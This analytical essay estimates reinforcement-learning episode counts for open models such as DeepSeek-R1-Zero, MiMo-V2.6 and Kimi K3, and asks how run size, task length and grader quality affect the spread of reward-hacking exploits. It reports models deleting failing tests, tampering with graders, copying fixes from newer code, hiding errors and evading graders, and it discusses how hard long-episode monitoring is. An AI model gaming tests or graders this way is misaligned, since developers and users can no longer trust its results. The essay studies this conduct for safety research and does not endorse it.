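### From DeepSeek-R1 to the open models of 2026

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives fairly complete training figures for R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million episodes. Each attempt was limited to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) until step 8,200, and to 65,536 after that.

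Those steps covered the set of questions 1.6 times, so the set must have had about 208,000 questions, with about 26 attempts at each. An exploit that works on only one question and appears once in 10,000 attempts would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing during the run. Among rare exploits, training in a run this broad mainly reinforces those that work on many tasks.

Episodes in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, are much longer, averaging between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. The tasks included writing software, doing office work and reproducing security bugs. At each step, a model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each, or about 25,000 episodes. Xiaomi shows a timeline of 30 steps for each of its two models. If that was the whole run, each model trained on about 750,000 episodes, a seventh as many as R1-Zero.

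*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, lists separate settings for different skills. For tool use, the model made 128 attempts at each task. If a run normalizes rewards within each group of attempts, a lone success among 128 gets an advantage nearly three times as large as a lone success among 16.

| Model and tasks | Tasks per step | Attempts per task | Episodes per step | Length in tokens |
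|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoning | 32 | 16 | 512 | at most 32,768, later 65,536 |
| K2-Horizon, reasoning | 64 | 16 | 1,024 | at most about 64,000 |
| K2-Horizon, tool use | 16 | 128 | 2,048 | at most about 128,000 |
| MiMo-V2.6, mixed tasks | 1,568 | 16 | 25,088 | 110,000–150,000 on average |

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, may have gone through nearly ten times as many episodes as R1-Zero. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a secondary account of Moonshot's report, K3's reinforcement learning used 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where an agent can run programs. The tenfold estimate assumes that each sandbox hosted one training attempt, but the count may include evaluations, failed launches or several sandboxes per attempt, so the number of episodes could be far lower.

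### Why the number of steps is misleading

R1-Zero had about 350 times as many updates as the 30 in Xiaomi's timeline, but each one raised its benchmark score much less. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain of 2.9 in log-odds. The larger MiMo model's score on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, a gain of 0.63. If that took 30 updates, the average gain per update was about 75 times R1-Zero's.

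The two gains are much closer per million episodes, at about 0.55 for R1-Zero and 0.84 for MiMo. The benchmarks differ, so the agreement could be partly a coincidence. But it makes sense, because averaging over a larger batch gives a more reliable direction, so developers can take a larger step. The number of episodes is probably better than the number of updates for comparing selection pressure between such runs.

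DeepSeek also weakened the KL penalty by replacing the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, which matters more in a longer run. With a fixed reference and DeepSeek's penalty weight of 0.001, an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 needs a reward gap of about 0.009 to reach a majority. Each replacement removes the penalty on the exploit's growth so far. R1-Zero's run contained 26 of these 400-step periods, so a gap of about 0.00035 could in principle have been enough if training had reached its optimum in every period. Xiaomi's training objective has no KL penalty.

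### How often a run samples a rare exploit

A run with 1,000 steps, 512 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task has 8.2 million episodes. If 0.1% of them are divergent, about 8,200 episodes give the exploit an advantage. A model that uses the exploit in one of every 10,000 such episodes will use it about 0.8 times on average in the whole run, with a 44% chance of never using it. If 1% of episodes are divergent, the model will use it about eight times on average, and almost certainly at least once.

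| Run | Episodes | Exploit samples if 0.1% are divergent | If 1% are divergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6, if the run had 30 steps | 0.75 million | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 0.5 | 5 |
| Example with 1,000 steps | 8.2 million | 0.8 | 8 |
| Kimi K3, if each sandbox was one episode | 51 million | 5 | 51 |

These are the expected numbers before training changes the exploit's frequency. They include only episodes used in training. Xiaomi generates more attempts than it uses because it discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

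A few samples are not enough to make the exploit common. Suppose honest attempts always fail on the divergent tasks, as with the faulty median test, so that each exploit is the only success in its group. With the step size of 0.23 used earlier, the eight samples would make the exploit about 0.1% more common. If developers raised the step size in proportion to the batch, starting from a batch of 256, the increase would still be only about 3%.

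The starting probability makes a large difference. If the exploit began at one in 100, the same run would sample it about 820 times. With the larger step size, those samples would raise its log-odds by almost 3, which would take it from 1% to about 15% of attempts on divergent tasks. Growth would be faster than this, because the exploit would be sampled more often as it became more common. At the run sizes that open developers have published, then, an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 and spreads only through its own successes would probably stay rare.

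### What longer episodes change

An agent that works longer meets more situations in which the intended behaviour and the highest-scoring behaviour differ. Suppose each action, such as editing a file or running a command, has a 0.1% chance of presenting such a situation. Then 1% of 10-action episodes, 10% of 100-action episodes and 63% of 1,000-action episodes contain at least one. The share of divergent episodes, f, can therefore rise even if the grader is no worse at judging any single action. It would rise less if these situations clustered in a few badly built environments.

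For the same amount of computation, longer episodes provide fewer rewards but about the same number of opportunities. A billion actions contain about a million opportunities, whether developers divide them into 100 million episodes of 10 actions or a million episodes of 1,000. The short episodes provide 100 million rewards, while the long ones provide only a million.

Each of those rewards also covers far more behaviour. The basic form of GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test early in a long task. Training reinforces the deletion if the agent then solves the problem honestly and passes, and discourages it if the agent later makes an unrelated mistake and fails. These accidental effects average out over many episodes, but this takes longer when each episode contains hundreds of other actions.

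Some systems give several agents one shared reward. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces a method that splits a complex task into parts and runs agents on them in parallel. In Xiaomi's training system, one episode can also contain several branches of dialogue, including those of subordinate agents. If one agent cheats, a shared reward can also reinforce what the other agents did.

Task length affects what an exploit earns, too. Suppose a task has many parts, an honest agent gets each part right 99% of the time, and the grader passes the result only if every part is right. A shortcut might guarantee success on a single part, while tampering with the final grader guarantees success on the whole task:

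| Parts in the task | Honest pass rate | Reward gap for a shortcut on one part | Reward gap for tampering with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.004 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.95 |

Longer tasks thus make a minor shortcut harder to learn and tampering more advantageous. On the 100-part task, about 17,000 episodes would have to use the shortcut before its advantage equalled one standard error, but a single case of tampering would be enough. An agent that took a shortcut on every part would also gain the full 0.63. Long tasks may therefore favour a general tendency to cut corners over any particular shortcut.

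Developers can assign credit to individual parts of an attempt. Xiaomi uses rules to find malformed tool calls and formatting errors within an attempt. It gives the flagged tokens no credit when the attempt does better than its group's average and a larger penalty when the attempt does worse. This works for mistakes that a rule can recognize, but an exploit that looks like ordinary work would still be rewarded along with the rest of the attempt.

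Longer episodes are harder to monitor because false alarms accumulate with each action, just as opportunities do. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest actions will flag 63% of honest 1,000-action episodes at least once. To keep that share below 10%, it can wrongly flag only about one honest action in 10,000.

### How much a model learns from each reward

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that long episodes make reinforcement learning extremely inefficient. During pre-training, a model learns something from every token it predicts. A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit of information about a whole episode, and about half a bit if the model passes 10% of the time. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning can give a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less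 information per hour of training than pre-training does.

A MiMo episode that earned only a pass or a fail would provide at most one bit of information for more than 100,000 tokens. Longer episodes have also made each reward more expensive. According to DeepSeek's report, training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), or about 4 cents per episode at $2 per GPU-hour. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, or about $3.45 per episode if the run had 30 steps.

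In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that increasing reinforcement learning brings poor returns. He uses OpenAI's benchmark results to compare more training with more inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer. He finds that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could make increases that large because they started with very little reinforcement learning, and he expects such increases to become impractical soon. If so, the number of episodes can't keep growing at its recent rate.

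Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, disputes part of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It notes that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. It also thinks training has probably become more efficient since the OpenAI models that Ord examined. One commenter objected on mathematical grounds to explaining the poor returns with the information argument. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation at every stage, the curve of performance against the logarithm of computation shifts sideways, but its slope stays the same. Returns diminish faster only if each unit of computation provides less information as training goes on, for instance because episodes keep getting longer.

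Developers can also make each reward more informative. For many programming tasks, Xiaomi uses a grader that compares all the attempts in a group and ranks the successful ones by quality. Sixteen pass/fail results contain at most 16 bits, while a complete ranking of 16 attempts contains about 44. The gain is modest, and some of the extra information may be wrong. If the grader consistently ranks attempts higher for merely looking careful, it creates a small reward gap in tasks where a pass/fail test would create none.

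The small amount of information in each episode does little to prevent training from reinforcing an exploit that the model already knows how to use. Raising a behaviour's frequency from one in 10,000 to one in two corresponds to only about 13 bits, though learning a new mathematical skill probably takes far more. R1-Zero's pass/fail results could have carried up to 5.3 million bits. The main obstacle to reinforcing a rare exploit is still that it seldom appears.

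*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) suggests that a small number of attempts from a long run can reproduce much of its effect. The experimenters trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning to imitate attempts from the last step of a completed run. With all 4,096 attempts, it matched the fully trained model. With only 16, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was within about 3 percentage points of the fully trained model's. Developers who fine-tune new models on old ones' successful attempts could pass on an exploit with similarly few examples, even if the new model never discovered it independently. Xiaomi's final models learned partly from teacher models that had been through reinforcement learning, although these teachers scored the student's own attempts token by token.

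### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours to produce R1-Zero and R1. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to a statement by DeepSeek that *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes. Reinforcement learning and the related data preparation added about 5% to the GPU-hours. Their share of the arithmetic was probably smaller. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the time is spent generating attempts.

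The share seems to have been larger for MiMo. Xiaomi's larger model has 42 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That would cost between $9 million and $42 million under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and H800 chips, so the $2.6 million for reinforcement learning would be 6% to 29% of the pre-training cost. This estimate is rough because Xiaomi may have used different chips.

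Information about closed models is much weaker. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that AI companies are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning and that it accounts for major gains in capability. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports that Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model. That report, if accurate, covers only one specialized coding model. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026, so outsiders cannot calculate how many episodes such a model was trained on.

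More computation also changes the reward gap, because honest skill improves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), usually called the ScaleRL study, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how. The researchers fitted the pass rate to an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C the compute used, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. Curves fitted to the early part of training closely predicted the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run.

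The ceiling limits how much training can reduce an exploit's advantage. Suppose R₀ is 0.3, A is 0.6 and B is 1. An exploit that always works then has a gap of 0.55 at C_mid, 0.43 after ten times as much compute and 0.40 after a hundred times as much. Late in such a run, more training hardly reduces the gap but still gives the exploit more chances to spread. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, notes that longer attempts and larger batches make early training less efficient but raise the ceiling. That would lower the long-run gap, at least for exploits that replace honest work.

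### Whether graders have kept up

If the number of episodes grows tenfold, the divergent share must fall tenfold to keep the expected number of exploit samples constant. Developers have improved their graders considerably since R1, but no published figures measure that share over time.

In 2025 DeepSeek avoided the problem partly by limiting its use of weak graders. It trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards, such as checking a final answer or running test cases, because it had found that learned reward models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large runs. For R1 it used reward models trained on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps with this signal could lead to reward hacking. Assuming the batch size stayed at 512, those 400 steps contained about 200,000 episodes.

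Xiaomi's checks in 2026 were much more extensive. A coding agent attempted each programming task four times, and an auditing agent looked for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed. Four attempts will reveal common errors but have only a 0.04% chance of including an exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts, so Xiaomi also used an agent solely to find exploits. It found many that had never appeared in training, and Xiaomi repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent could find no more. These repairs lower f for exploits that the agent can find, though the trained model may eventually discover others.

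Xiaomi also tried to make cheating less likely from the start. In early experiments, the model tended to cheat, for example by downloading a newer version of a program and copying the fix. Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples in which the model notices the faulty reasoning and returns to the task. It reports that these examples helped but doesn't give the rate of cheating before and after.

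During reinforcement learning, the grader gave zero reward to attempts it confirmed had relied on a leaked or external answer. These stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. With 25,000 episodes per step, that allows up to 500 confirmed cases in each step, so some exploits may be much more common than one in 10,000. A flat rate is encouraging, but it would also result if the model had learned to evade the grader, as the models in Wong and colleagues' experiments did.

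An experiment on the smaller MiMo model gives more direct evidence that better grading matters. Xiaomi trained it on programming tasks with and without the grader that compares attempts. Without the comparisons, the model increasingly hid errors, relaxed input checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation. With them, it tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request, and its pass rate kept improving through step 52. Xiaomi doesn't report how often the model did these things, so the experiment doesn't show how much the grader reduced the reward gap. Grading of all kinds took 12.7% of the larger model's reinforcement learning budget.

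The scale of training has probably grown faster than graders have improved for long, open-ended tasks, where opportunities to exploit the grader and false alarms accumulate with every action and no simple test covers the whole result. The published figures don't show this for short tasks whose answers a program can check. Settling the question would require running the same exploit-finding agent on each year's training environments and publishing the share it could exploit alongside the number of episodes. Xiaomi plots that share over successive rounds of repair, but only for its own environments and a single generation of models.
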